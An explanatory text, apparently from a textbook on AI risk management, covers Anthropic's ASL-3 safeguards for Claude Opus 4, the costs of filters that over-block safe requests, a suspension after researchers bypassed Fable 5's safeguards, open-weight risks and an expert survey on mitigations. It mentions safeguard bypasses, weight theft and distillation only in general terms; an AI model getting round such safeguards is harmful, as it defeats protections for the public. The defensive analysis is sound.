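Testers sometimes can't tell whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't determined that the model was far enough below one. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger rules, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, although it hadn't yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

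Some of the ASL-3 measures were meant to prevent misuse by ordinary users. Filters checked questions and answers for help with these weapons. Anthropic made the filters narrow, to block extended help with a weapon but not necessarily single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

Other measures protected the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave its computers. If the weights filled one terabyte, copying them would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second but nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second, which would give security staff far more time to notice.

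The decision was sensible because Anthropic could remove the protections if the model turned out to be less dangerous than it feared, after inconveniencing some users. Releasing a dangerous model without them might have caused harm that the company could not undo. This argument is weaker for filters that block a large share of ordinary questions. Precautions also have to work everywhere the model runs, and Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' chats.

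### Decisions based on one assessment alone

A developer that considers only the unsafe answers found in testing may block far too many harmless requests. Suppose a filter on the medication app blocks 90% of unsafe answers but also 5% of safe ones. Each month it would block 180 unsafe answers and 1,990 safe ones, or about 11 safe answers for every unsafe one. This may be worthwhile if people can easily phone a pharmacist instead, but not if some of them stop taking medicine they need. A risk assessment should therefore also count the harm from blocking safe answers.

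An average can hide how much a filter affects some users. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they blocked almost all biology questions, so people asking about symptoms or lab results were affected much more than the average suggests. Anthropic knowingly accepted this because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August, after consulting experts about which questions were harmless, Anthropic changed the filter and cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The new filter still blocked professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology.

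Governments can also overreact to a single result. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

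In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, which suggests that the bypass added little risk. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the suspension clearly disrupted its customers' work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Even the American organisations that regained Mythos 5 first had spent about two weeks without a tool they used to find flaws in their own software.

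A risk estimate without good tests can cause the opposite mistake. A company might rate the risk from a model as low because only 200 vetted organisations can use it, and see little reason to test what the model could do without safeguards. That rating would no longer hold if someone stole the weights or the company published them, because the access limits would not apply. Anthropic also worries about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers and could then release a similarly capable model without the safeguards.

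The developer of an open-weight model can reduce the hazard before release and help society reduce the severity of any harm, but has little control over anything in between. It also can't take back published weights, so before release it should test the model with its safeguards removed and after hostile retraining, and estimate the risk assuming anyone can use it. If that risk is too high, the developer should keep the weights private.

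### What 76 experts expected to work

Researchers have little direct evidence about which measures prevent the most harm, so Uuk and colleagues asked experts. They narrowed 37 measures to 27 after a workshop and a small trial survey. They then invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to take the main survey, and 76 completed it.

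The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public health and safety (including those weapons), and discrimination. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Nearly two-thirds chose outside audits of models before release, more than chose any other measure. The table gives some other results.

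| Measure | Share of experts who agreed it would work, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside audit of the model before deployment | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

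Most of these measures help people find risks but don't reduce them. If an audit finds a dangerous ability, for example, the developer still has to retrain the model, restrict access or add a filter to protect people. Of the six measures in the table, only filtering directly stops a harmful answer from reaching a user.

About 9% of the experts thought identity checks weren't technically feasible, and 8% thought the same of unlearning, two of the highest shares for any measure. The doubt about identity checks looks dated now that Anthropic has built its access programme around them, although it is much harder to predict what users will do than to verify who they are.

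The survey probably makes the measures look better than they would be in practice. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Some participants objected that these were big assumptions. Only six of the 76 participants worked in industry, where people might have been more sceptical about the practicalities. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire but didn't finish it.

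The questions were also very general, and participants said they would have preferred specific scenarios, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen. A filter might work well against a novice and badly against a state laboratory, but each expert could give only one rating for the whole category. The percentages also don't measure cost or the size of the benefit, so a mitigation that 90% of experts expected to help a little would rank above one that half expected to prevent most of the harm.
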